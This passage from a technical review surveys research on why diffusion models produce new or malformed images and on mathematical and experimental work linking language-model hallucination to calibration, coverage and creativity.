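This account also explains how guidance can make images both sharper and more alike. The two networks are fixed, so their errors are the same every time, and similar noisy images all move towards the same sharp image. When Backour and colleagues raised the guidance weight for one pair of models trained on artificial data with ten clusters, the samples stayed on real clusters but concentrated on fewer of them. This mechanism doesn't depend on labels, so autoguidance should also lose variety if the weight is high enough.

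The two explanations predict different results when two models guide each other. If guidance works by correcting errors, it should help only the better model. But when Backour and colleagues paired Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CommonCanvas, a model trained on different images, each improved when pushed away from the other. Not every pair behaved this way, and error correction still explains the dropout experiment well.

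Autoguidance also has practical limits. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), colours became over-saturated at weights above about 2. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a suitable weak version of a large model is often impractical to obtain, and that a poor choice fails to remove bad images. For diffusion models that generate text, *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) found that only checkpoints from early in training worked as guides.

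### Why a perfect model would only copy

A generator that returned random training images would score almost perfectly on precision, recall and FID, which measure quality and diversity but not originality. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a perfectly trained diffusion model would be such a generator.

The reason is that the best possible guess can be calculated exactly for a finite training set $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Leaving out a rescaling of the images, it is

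$$D(x) = \sum_i W_i\, y_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

The guess $D(x)$ is an average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to the current noisy image $x$. For two training images of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1), it is $D(x) = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the pixel is at 0.2, the guess is 0.20 (a middling grey) at a noise level of 1, but 0.98 (almost white) at a noise level of 0.3. Each step makes the pixel whiter, which moves the next guess closer to white, and the process ends at one of the two training images.

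Trained models do produce new images, so they must fail to learn this ideal function. Kamb and Ganguli identify two causes in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. One is locality, meaning that the guess for each pixel depends only on the patch around it. The other is translation symmetry, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

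With translation symmetry alone, a model could produce only shifted copies of its training images. Locality has a much larger effect. The weights for each pixel $u$ now compare only the patches $\Omega_u$ around it:

$$W_i(u) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert x_{\Omega_u}-y_{i,\Omega_u}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)$$

Distant parts of the image can therefore match different training images. With both properties, any training patch can also appear anywhere in the image, and the result is a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbours.

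Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. With patches of 3×3 pixels, each pixel in the finished image must be black or white and match the majority colour in its patch. If we divide an image 32 pixels wide into 16 pairs of columns and colour each pair black or white, every pixel matches at least six of the nine pixels in its patch. Vertical stripes alone therefore give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible results from two training images.

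These results are creative or wrong depending on what the two training images were meant to represent, although the same mechanism produces them either way. If the training images were examples of black-and-white patterns, the stripes are valid new patterns, but if they were examples of single-coloured images, all but two of the 65,536 results are errors.

### Trousers with three legs

In trained networks, the patches shrink as generation proceeds. The network first sets the rough layout using large patches, then fills in the details using patches less than about five pixels wide. At this later stage, two distant parts of a garment can each develop into a sleeve or a trouser leg without information about how many the garment already has. Networks trained on small pictures of clothes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. The theory predicted the same deformities when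 given the same starting noise.

Kamb and Ganguli compared predicted and actual pixel values using $r^2$, the share of variation that a prediction explains. For two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets, the median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96. The images were at most 32 pixels wide, and the predictions depended on the trained networks as well as the training images, because the patch sizes were fitted to each network. Predicting individual images, including their mistakes, is still an unusually demanding test for a theory of a neural network.

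The theory is less accurate for networks with self-attention, which lets each part of an image use information from every other part. On 100 images from such a network, the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. In the largest group of images, attention seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. Other images were coherent but looked little like the prediction. Most large image generators use attention, so the theory only partly applies to them.

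### Does locality come from the network or the images?

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes from strong correlations between some pixels in the training images, not from convolution. If so, networks built differently might have the same problem. The best linear denoiser has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, yet it showed similar locality. The paper's formula, based on these correlations, also matched a trained network better than earlier formulas had.

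In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) conclude that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of one network, with different numbers of pooling layers, on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network so that its guess for each pixel can draw on a wider area. With four layers, the network mostly produced copies of the training photographs. With three, it produced new and fairly realistic faces, and with two, it produced badly distorted ones.

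Changing a single design choice thus moved the output from copies to new faces to malformed ones. This is direct evidence that originality and errors share a cause, at least with so few training images. But locality can't be the only cause of bad images, because reducing the network's channels (its capacity at each position) blurred the faces without changing the area each pixel depended on.

Large generators may also depend on local information. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) restricted every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion to windows of 13×13 positions, and the model still produced coherent images. However, information can still travel across an image through several layers, and the result doesn't show that locality causes the model's mistakes.

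### Mode interpolation

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes malformed images to sharp boundaries between modes, which are separate groups of valid images. In the one-pixel example, the ideal guess jumps from black to white as $x$ passes zero, and the jump gets steeper as the noise falls. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. At a noise level of 0.1, the ideal guess for a pixel at 0.03 is almost pure white (0.995), but a network whose output rises only a tenth as steeply would output about 0.3. If this were the last step, the pixel would be grey, which it is in neither training image.

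Aithal and colleagues trained a model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and it produced some numbers between the clusters. These in-between numbers became rarer with more training data, more generation steps or a wider gap between clusters. They disappeared when the researchers replaced the network with the exact function for the true distribution. Locality can't explain this result, because a single number has no patches.

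The two explanations are harder to separate for images. In another test, the training images contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the generated images contained two of the same shape. Aithal and colleagues found that images with two squares lay between two groups of valid images in the network's internal representation, which suggests interpolation. But a local model could make the same mistake, since two distant patches can each become a square independently. Another of their models, trained on 5,000 photographs of normal hands, produced hands with six to eight fingers, and either explanation could account for those too.

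Interpolation, like locality, can lead to useful new images as well as errors. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had steered a model to combine desired attributes in ways absent from its training data.

### Whether the errors can be removed separately

Errors and originality have a common cause, but reducing errors doesn't always reduce originality. Kamb and Ganguli's ideal model fits the training set perfectly and therefore copies it. The exact function that Aithal and colleagues used fits the true distribution behind the training data, so it gives new values without the errors. The conflict arises because a real model has only a finite sample and has to estimate what lies between and beyond its examples. Attention seems to be one of the better ways to do this, since it makes images more coherent without turning them into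 copies.

A program may also be able to detect errors. In Aithal's experiments, the denoiser's predictions kept changing late in the process for malformed images but stabilized for normal ones. Discarding images with unstable predictions removed 95% of the errors in the shapes test and kept 95% of the valid images. For hands, it removed 80% of the malformed images and kept 81% of the rest. Among the labelled hands, this would cut the malformed share from 31% to about 10%. The tests didn't measure whether the filter discards unusual but valid images more often than ordinary ones, which would reduce originality.

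The evidence that new and malformed images share a cause comes mostly from small image models without guidance, and the most accurate predictions are for convolutional networks. Language models generally use attention and choose among discrete tokens, so explanations based on pixel patches or smooth interpolation between pixel values do not directly apply to them. Only separate experiments can show whether language models' errors and new ideas share a cause.

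## Proofs that a generator covering everything valid must also err

Kamb and Ganguli showed that a perfectly trained image generator would only copy its training set. Similarly, a language model can avoid mistakes by repeating only true statements from its training data, but it will get some facts wrong if it goes beyond them. Two lines of mathematical work address how much error this must cause. One sets a minimum error rate for trained models. The other treats generation as a game against an opponent to determine what any algorithm could achieve.

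### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact, that all the training data is true, and that the model writes without a prompt.

Their theorem depends on monofacts, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The number of monofacts divided by the number of documents $n$ estimates the chance that the next document would state a fact missing from the training data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. It works because, if we remove one training document at random, the remaining documents lack its fact only if that fact was a monofact.

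The theorem also depends on the calibration of whole statements, which is a different property from the single-token calibration discussed earlier with the random digits and US states. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the statements it produces with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text.

Suppose 30% of new documents would state facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must then also give about 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false statements. In the simplest version of the theorem, where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

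$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $|F|$ is the number of true statements of this kind and $|H|$ the number of plausible false ones. Suppose a million documents contain 300,000 monofacts, the model's miscalibration is 0.05, and there are a million false statements for every true one. The minimum hallucination rate is then 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 24%.

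This minimum can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that errs no more often than the monofact share. But calibration alone doesn't keep a model near the minimum, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would be calibrated and almost always wrong.

A model that only recited its training data would never hallucinate, so by the theorem its miscalibration in the example above would be at least 29%. It could still be very diverse, reciting the 300,000 monofacts and many other facts with equal probability. The theorem therefore implies a tradeoff between avoiding errors and being original, but it doesn't limit diversity among known facts.

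The theorem applies to the distribution that a program actually samples from. Lowering the temperature or cutting off the tail can therefore reduce errors below the monofact share by making that distribution less calibrated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this reduction.

The argument also doesn't cover every invented statement. The titles of published papers usually appear in many places, such as CVs and indexes, so few of them are monofacts. Kalai and Vempala conclude that fabricated references must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. Systematic facts are another exception. A model that has learnt the rule for comparing numbers can state that 17 is less than 124,398 without guessing, even if nobody had ever written that down.

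### Telling valid text from invalid text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to other errors by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. Half the items in the test are valid text from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from the set $E$ of all plausible errors. To turn a language model into a classifier, they accept an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They prove that

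$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $V$ is the set of valid texts and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The proof follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. The model gives every error that the classifier accepts a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of all errors accepted is at most the probability that the model produces one of these accepted errors. Valid text that the classifier rejects lies below the threshold. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid texts make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so the rest must fall on errors. Adding the two failure rates gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

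For example, when a prompt asks for a person's birthday, 364 dates are wrong, while the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, so $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of the items wrong and $\delta$ is zero, the model's error rate is at least 19.5%. The monofact result also applies to prompts, so if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

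A small $\delta$ is a reasonable assumption for a base model. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so ordinary training tends to remove the mismatch. A small $\delta$ is also a weaker requirement than calibration at every probability.

Some errors in this framework occur because the model is too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so it can't complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" differently. It is wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". A model that uses more of the preceding words avoids this error without giving up any valid sentence. Kalai and colleagues give a more recent example. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1,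 which reasons before it answers, correctly counted one.

### Declining to answer

More capacity doesn't help a model produce a birthday that it has no way to determine, but the model can still output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use this to reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answered questions from a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text and would produce few new statements outside arithmetic.

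They argue that models keep guessing partly because tests reward it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, even a random date has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

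The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $c$ of being right then has an expected score of $c - (1-c)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only if $c > t$.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
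| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Abstaining doesn't remove useful variety when a question has only one right answer, such as a person's birthday. It could remove some when a question has many right answers and the model is unsure of each, because the model might withhold valid answers along with false ones.

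### The bound in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the monofact theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, and trained them on sets of 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the monofact share by changing how often facts repeated.

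As the monofact share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%, half the slope a perfectly calibrated model would show. This is still consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. At a monofact share of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50%, the theorem requires miscalibration of at least about 50%.

They then kept the monofact share fixed and deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some randomly chosen training examples more than once. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 examples, about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases.

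Miao and Kearns got mixed results when they applied the same method to neural language models fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's error rate when asked for particular facts stayed about level, though it would have kept falling under normal training. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum error rate, but a model's actual rate can stay well above it.

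Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learnt with confidence, and warn that the model may then produce those facts too often. They tracked only hallucination, miscalibration and accuracy during fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may have come with a loss of diversity.

### Generation as a game

The monofact theorem is about facts without any pattern. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) instead ask what an algorithm can achieve when the valid outputs follow some rule but the algorithm doesn't know which one. They call any infinite set of strings a language. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list that both players know, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string without being told whether it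 is valid.

The algorithm generates in the limit if, after some step, all its outputs are valid and none has already appeared among the examples. It may make any finite number of errors before then, and it doesn't have to detect that it has reached that point.

Suppose the target is either the set of all strings or the set of even-length strings. An algorithm that outputs only even-length strings is valid in both cases. If it also outputs odd-length strings, it covers more when the target is the full set but makes errors when the target is the even-length set. The algorithm can wait to output odd-length strings until one appears in its input, because one must eventually appear if the target is the full set.

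Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because an older result showed that algorithms often cannot identify the target language, even with unlimited time. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the method. At step $n$, the algorithm considers the first $n$ languages on the list. From these it picks out a sequence of languages that contain all the examples so far, each inside the one before, and generates from the innermost. The target is eventually in this sequence, and every language inside it contains only valid strings.

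The outputs may become very narrow as the algorithm moves inward. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early phase to hallucination and its later phase to mode collapse, and leave open whether an algorithm could avoid both.

### Why full breadth leads to errors

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) require a generator's range, the set of strings it can produce, to become exactly the set of unseen valid strings. They prove that for most interesting lists of languages, no generator in a very large class can do this.

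A simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows the difficulty. The strings are whole numbers, and the candidates are "all numbers from 0 up", "all numbers from −1 up", "all numbers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". A generator can easily stay valid by outputting one more than the largest number it has seen.

Now suppose a generator is claimed to achieve full breadth. The adversary reveals numbers as if the target were "0 up" until the generator's range is exactly "0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues as if the target were "−1 up" until the generator's range matches again, then does the same with −2, and so on. If the generator's range never matches one of these targets, the generator fails for that target. Otherwise the adversary continues forever and reveals every whole number, so the target is "all whole numbers" and the generator's range has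 been too small infinitely many times. The generator could prevent this by always including lower numbers, but then it would be wrong whenever the target has a lowest number.

No finite set of examples can establish that the target is "all whole numbers", because every finite set has a smallest member and also fits a candidate that starts at that number. The two-language example doesn't have this problem, because a single odd-length string is enough to tell which language is the target.

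The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers any generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. This includes every generator that writes one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token. The theorem holds even when the examples are independent random draws from the target, rather than presented in an order chosen to mislead the generator. It also holds when the generator may miss a finite number of valid strings, provided the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing.

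Full breadth becomes possible for every countable list of languages if the algorithm also sees examples of invalid strings. It can then choose the first language on the list that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong language before the target differs from it on at least one string, and the algorithm rejects that language once the string appears with its label. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the algorithm eventually settles on the target and can generate all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training feedback may provide some of this negative information.

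### Covering half the target

Missing all but a handful of valid strings and missing only half of them both count as failures of full breadth. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measured the difference. They put the strings of the target $K$ in a fixed order, for example by importance. If $O$ is the set of valid strings that the algorithm ever outputs, its lower density is

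$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap \{\text{first } N \text{ strings of } K\}|}{N}$$

Density is roughly the share of the target that the algorithm is sure to cover in every long enough initial stretch. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that outputs only powers of 10 when every positive whole number is valid. It never makes an error, but it covers only six of the numbers from 2 to a million, and its density is zero.

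The original algorithm can also have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found another algorithm that is eventually valid and always covers at least an eighth of the target. They also explained why no algorithm can guarantee more than half. The adversary can always reveal the earliest string that neither player has used, and the algorithm gets no credit for strings the adversary revealed first. Since the players alternate turns, the adversary claims about half of any initial stretch, even if the algorithm knows the target from the start.

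In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) closed this gap by proving that, for every countable list of languages, an algorithm can be valid in the limit and still cover half of the target. Not knowing the target therefore does not lower the density an algorithm can guarantee. The result also extends to an adversary that reveals only part of the target. If that part has a density of at least 40%, the algorithm can cover at least 20% of the whole.

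The simpler algorithm of Cai and colleagues avoids narrowing its guess at the target too fast. It outputs the smallest unused number in its current guess and considers narrower guesses only after the current one has stayed the same for a very long time. An example outside the current guess shows that the guess was too narrow, and the algorithm loses that number to the adversary. Because of the long waits, such losses among the first $n$ numbers grow only as fast as the logarithm of $n$, so their effect on density disappears as $n$ grows.

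The limit of one half depends on what the adversary and the algorithm are allowed to do. Cai and colleagues proved that if the adversary must fix its order in advance, an algorithm that makes random choices can cover $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, on average. If the algorithm gets $C$ outputs for each example, the natural limit rises to $C/(C+1)$, which is 90% for nine outputs. Much of the missing half is therefore lost because the adversary lists strings before the algorithm can output them, which has nothing to do with hallucination.

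### Gaps that an average can hide

Covering half of a language overall can leave large parts of it untouched. Return to the whole numbers, and suppose a cautious generator never goes below the smallest number it has seen. The adversary reveals 0, −1, −2, −3 and so on, while the generator outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The generator covers half of all numbers but no negative ones. (The adversary can fill in the positive numbers later, at widely spaced steps.)

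In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) use a stricter measure that detects such gaps by requiring good coverage in every sufficiently large region. For one-dimensional languages, such as sets of whole numbers, they calculate the best possible guarantee for each target. This guarantee can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list of candidates.

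The number-line example is a mild case, because the generator can output the number just below each new smallest number the adversary reveals. This strategy recovers about half of the negative numbers in the countdown and makes only one error if the target has a lowest number.

Other lists allow no such remedy. Suppose the adversary first reveals strings from a narrow language and then moves through a series of wider ones, each of which adds a layer of new strings. A generator that must stay valid cannot safely use a layer until the adversary has revealed its first string. If a layer has $m$ strings in some region, the generator can therefore secure only $m/2$ of them, rounded down. When a region has ten strings, the generator can secure five if they form five layers of two, four if they form two layers of five, and none if they form ten layers of one. A long series of languages does no harm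 if the layers are large, but many small layers can leave the generator with no strings in a region.

In one dimension, a single generator can achieve the best local guarantee for every target on the list. Kleinberg and Wei proved that this can fail in two or more dimensions. They study such spaces because language models represent texts as lists of numbers, in which each number is a coordinate. In their example, one generator covers at least a quarter of every large region if the target is a particular language $K_0$. Another generator covers at least half if the target is any other language on the list. No generator can do both, because if one guarantees a share $x$ for $K_0$ and a share $y$ for the others, then

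$$x + y \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The regions are rectangles, some of which need good coverage along rows and others along columns. Roughly speaking, each small square of four points provides one useful output, which can help cover a row or a column but not both. The generator has to choose before it has seen enough examples to identify the target. All the generators here are eventually valid, so the conflict is between breadth for one target and breadth for another. A designer has to decide which possible targets matter more, not whether to accept more errors.

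### Permitting errors forever

The theorems on density all require the algorithm to eventually stop making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) and, a month later, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* by Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) dropped this requirement. Panigrahi and colleagues allow an algorithm to err forever, as long as the share of steps with an error is at most $\beta$ in the long run.

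Allowing errors to continue lets an algorithm handle more lists of languages. For every positive $\beta$, there is a list for which an algorithm can achieve an error rate of $\beta$ but no lower. Even when the rate must be zero, an algorithm can handle some lists that would be impossible if errors had to stop, because a zero rate still allows infinitely many errors if they become increasingly rare.

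The theorems give less support to the idea that allowing more errors increases breadth. For example, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that there is a list of languages for which an algorithm can cover a quarter of the target with an error rate of 10%. No algorithm can achieve a lower error rate for that list, even by covering less of the target, or cover more than a quarter, even by making more errors.

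Allowing a generator to make errors helps only when the list of possible languages is uncountable, meaning too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable list, because each program is a finite text. For a countable list, a generator can stop making errors and still reach a coverage of one half, so the direct relevance to language models is small.

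Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that any measured error rate can depend on whether repeated outputs are counted. Suppose a generator repeats one correct string 99 times, outputs a new false string, and then starts again with another correct string. Only 1% of its outputs are false, but a user who removes duplicates to get more variety would find that half of the remaining strings are false.

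### From the theorems to real samplers

The theorems on full breadth depend only on which texts a generator can produce, and those are the same at every temperature above zero. So the theorems don't prove that raising a model's temperature must make it less reliable.

An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so it already has full breadth in this sense. It also counts as hallucinating, even if only one in a trillion of its outputs is false. Truncation changes which strings a model can produce, so the theorems apply more directly to top-p or min-p than to temperature. Even for truncation, they don't specify how often errors must occur.

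The adversary's choice of order explains the limit of one half, but the obstacle to full breadth remains even when examples arrive at random. The theorem is still a worst-case result, since it shows that each generator fails on at least one language in the list. It doesn't show that a model fails on English, where people have a great deal of prior knowledge about which rules are plausible.

The positive results don't transfer directly to deployed models either. Density counts every valid string that an algorithm outputs over an endless stream of new examples, but at any given moment the algorithm may be generating from a very small part of the target. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some lists, an algorithm that must name the language it is generating from will name extremely sparse ones again and again. Once training ends, a model samples from one fixed distribution, so a guarantee about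 endless learning doesn't establish how varied its next hundred answers will be.

Full breadth is also a far stronger requirement than more diversity. A user who wants twenty different stories doesn't need a model that can write every good story and no bad one. The theorems don't prevent a model from going from one valid answer to twenty without an error. OLMo-2-7B's random numbers were varied and almost always valid, which shows that this is possible for short tasks.

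The monofact theorem is more useful for judging samplers because it does involve probabilities. It predicts that a model that matches the distribution of real text will make errors when it goes beyond its training data on arbitrary facts. Naming a US state doesn't require going beyond the training data, since every state appears there many times. Writing a biography of an obscure person does, and a sampler that spreads probability over more birthdays mainly adds wrong ones. In a short story, however, an invented birthday is not an error.

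## Experiments on whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

The monofact theorem links errors to originality for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Some researchers make the much broader claim that hallucination and creativity in language models have the same source. If so, making a model more truthful might also make it less inventive.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, argue partly from history that hallucination and creativity have a common source. They cite Copernicus's sun-centred solar system, which looked like a factual error to his contemporaries, and Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. They also cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has linked hallucination to creativity. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly attributes original text and plausible falsehoods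 to the same mechanisms, and concludes that no single configuration of a model suits every task.

The historical examples are weak. Copernicus's critics mistook a better theory for a false one, whereas a hallucination is false. Fleming's accident was a real event that he had to notice and interpret.

The mathematical analysis that Jiang and colleagues cite doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that hallucination can enhance creativity, which is the point in dispute. It defines creativity as the entropy of the next-token distribution divided by the highest possible entropy, and treats hallucination as the choice of improbable tokens. Entropy also can't distinguish good variety from bad. A model has an entropy of $\ln 2$ whether it is split evenly between two good openings for a story or between a right date and a wrong one.

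In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish creativity, which is deliberate and need not be inaccurate, from hallucination, which is unintended and inaccurate. They accept a grey zone, since hallucinated output can be useful in creative writing. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Bown responds to Altman that people can be creative without getting their facts wrong.

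These distinctions classify outputs, but a model may still invent a fictional character's birthday and a real person's in exactly the same way.

### Mechanism, correlation and intervention

Even if hallucination and creativity share a mechanism, it may be possible to reduce one without reducing the other. Attention seemed to do this in small image generators.

A correlation across models between hallucination and creativity is also poor evidence about a tradeoff, and can even have the opposite sign. Suppose raising the temperature takes a weak model from two good ideas and 40% errors to three good ideas and 50% errors, and a stronger model from five good ideas and 10% errors to six good ideas and 20% errors. Each model has a tradeoff, but across the two models, more good ideas go with fewer errors.

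To learn whether reducing hallucination costs creativity, researchers have to reduce hallucination in a given model and measure both before and after.

### Answers taken from different layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) used a technique called Layer-Skip to take answers from the earlier layers as well. They tested four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on 856 factual questions, each with at least three accepted answers, and drew 50 answers per question from each layer.

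The hallucination score is the share of the 50 responses that contain no accepted answer. The creativity score is the number of semantically distinct answers among the correct responses, judged by the similarity of their embeddings. Both scores rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1. The 13-billion-parameter model had the highest creativity and hallucination scores of the four, but the models came from different Llama generations, so they differed in more than size.

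He et al. conclude that creativity comes with hallucination. Their definition doesn't count false answers as creative, so frequent errors limit the creativity score. If 96% of 50 answers are wrong, only two are correct, and the score can't exceed two. The study therefore can't show that hallucinations are creative.

The effect of temperature, on the other hand, is close to what the softmax formula predicts for any model that usually answers correctly. Suppose a model gives three correct answers probabilities of 90%, 4% and 1% at $T=1$, and a wrong answer 5%. The expected number of different correct answers in 50 draws is

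$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^{50}\right] \approx 2.3$$

At $T=0.6$, the number is only about 1.3, and the error rate falls from 5% to 0.8%. A higher temperature makes both the rare correct answers and the wrong one more likely, even if they have nothing else in common.

Factual questions are also a narrow test of creativity, because recalling an accepted answer requires no originality. In TriviaQA, the source of 600 of the questions, the accepted answers are often different names for the same thing, so some of the measured creativity may be variety in naming.

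He and colleagues also looked for the layer with the best balance, using the score

$$S = 0.5\,C + 0.5\,(1-E)$$

where $E$ is the error rate and $C$ is creativity rescaled so that the least creative layer gets 0 and the most creative gets 1. They favoured layer 8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 4 for the 13-billion one, both far from the end of the stack. For Llama 3 8B, layer 30 scored best, but they recommended a much earlier layer to save computation.

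The rescaling can make a small gain in variety outweigh a large loss of accuracy. Suppose the layers produce between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct correct answers per question. A layer with 1.0 distinct correct answers and a 30% error rate scores 0.35, while a layer with 1.2 and an 80% error rate scores 0.60, so the layer selected as optimal could be one that is usually wrong.

It is also unclear whether the answers came from the early layers alone. He et al. say they used speculative decoding, in which the full model normally checks and corrects an early layer's draft. If it did so here, the answers attributed to early layers partly reflect the later layers.

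### Definitions that decide the answer in advance

Other tests of creativity require truth even more strictly. *CREATE*, by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), tests models on producing chains of facts that connect two things, such as an actor and a kind of film. Dakota Johnson's link to her former stepfather, Antonio Banderas, counts as stronger than her link to an ordinary co-star, since she has had few stepfathers and many co-stars. A chain gets the score of its weakest link, and a single false link reduces its quality to zero, so a hallucinated connection can never add to creativity under this definition.

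*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) measures creativity by semantic entropy, which other researchers had devised as a warning sign of hallucination. The program samples ten possible next steps, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. High semantic entropy suggests that the model is guessing when a question has one right answer, but Tan and colleagues interpret it as breadth of ideas when the problem is open-ended. They judge separately whether the final solution works.

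Semantic entropy is a reasonable measure of either hallucination or creativity, but a study that used it to measure both on the same outputs would find them perfectly correlated, whatever the outputs were.

### Three ways to reduce hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly. They applied three methods for reducing hallucination to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared creativity with and without each method. They had expected all three methods to reduce creativity.

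In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and then revises the draft. If the draft says a scientist was born in Vienna, one question might be "Where was she born?"

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes the token probabilities instead. At each step, it finds the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and scores each token by

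$$\log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

Suppose the final layer gives a common misconception 50% and the right answer 40%, while the early layer gives them 50% and 10%. The ratios of final to early probability are 1 and 4, so after rescaling the right answer has 80% of the probability. The idea is that knowledge emerging in the later layers is more reliable than the early layers' predictions.

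Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues searched coding tutorials, documentation and programs, and added the top three passages.

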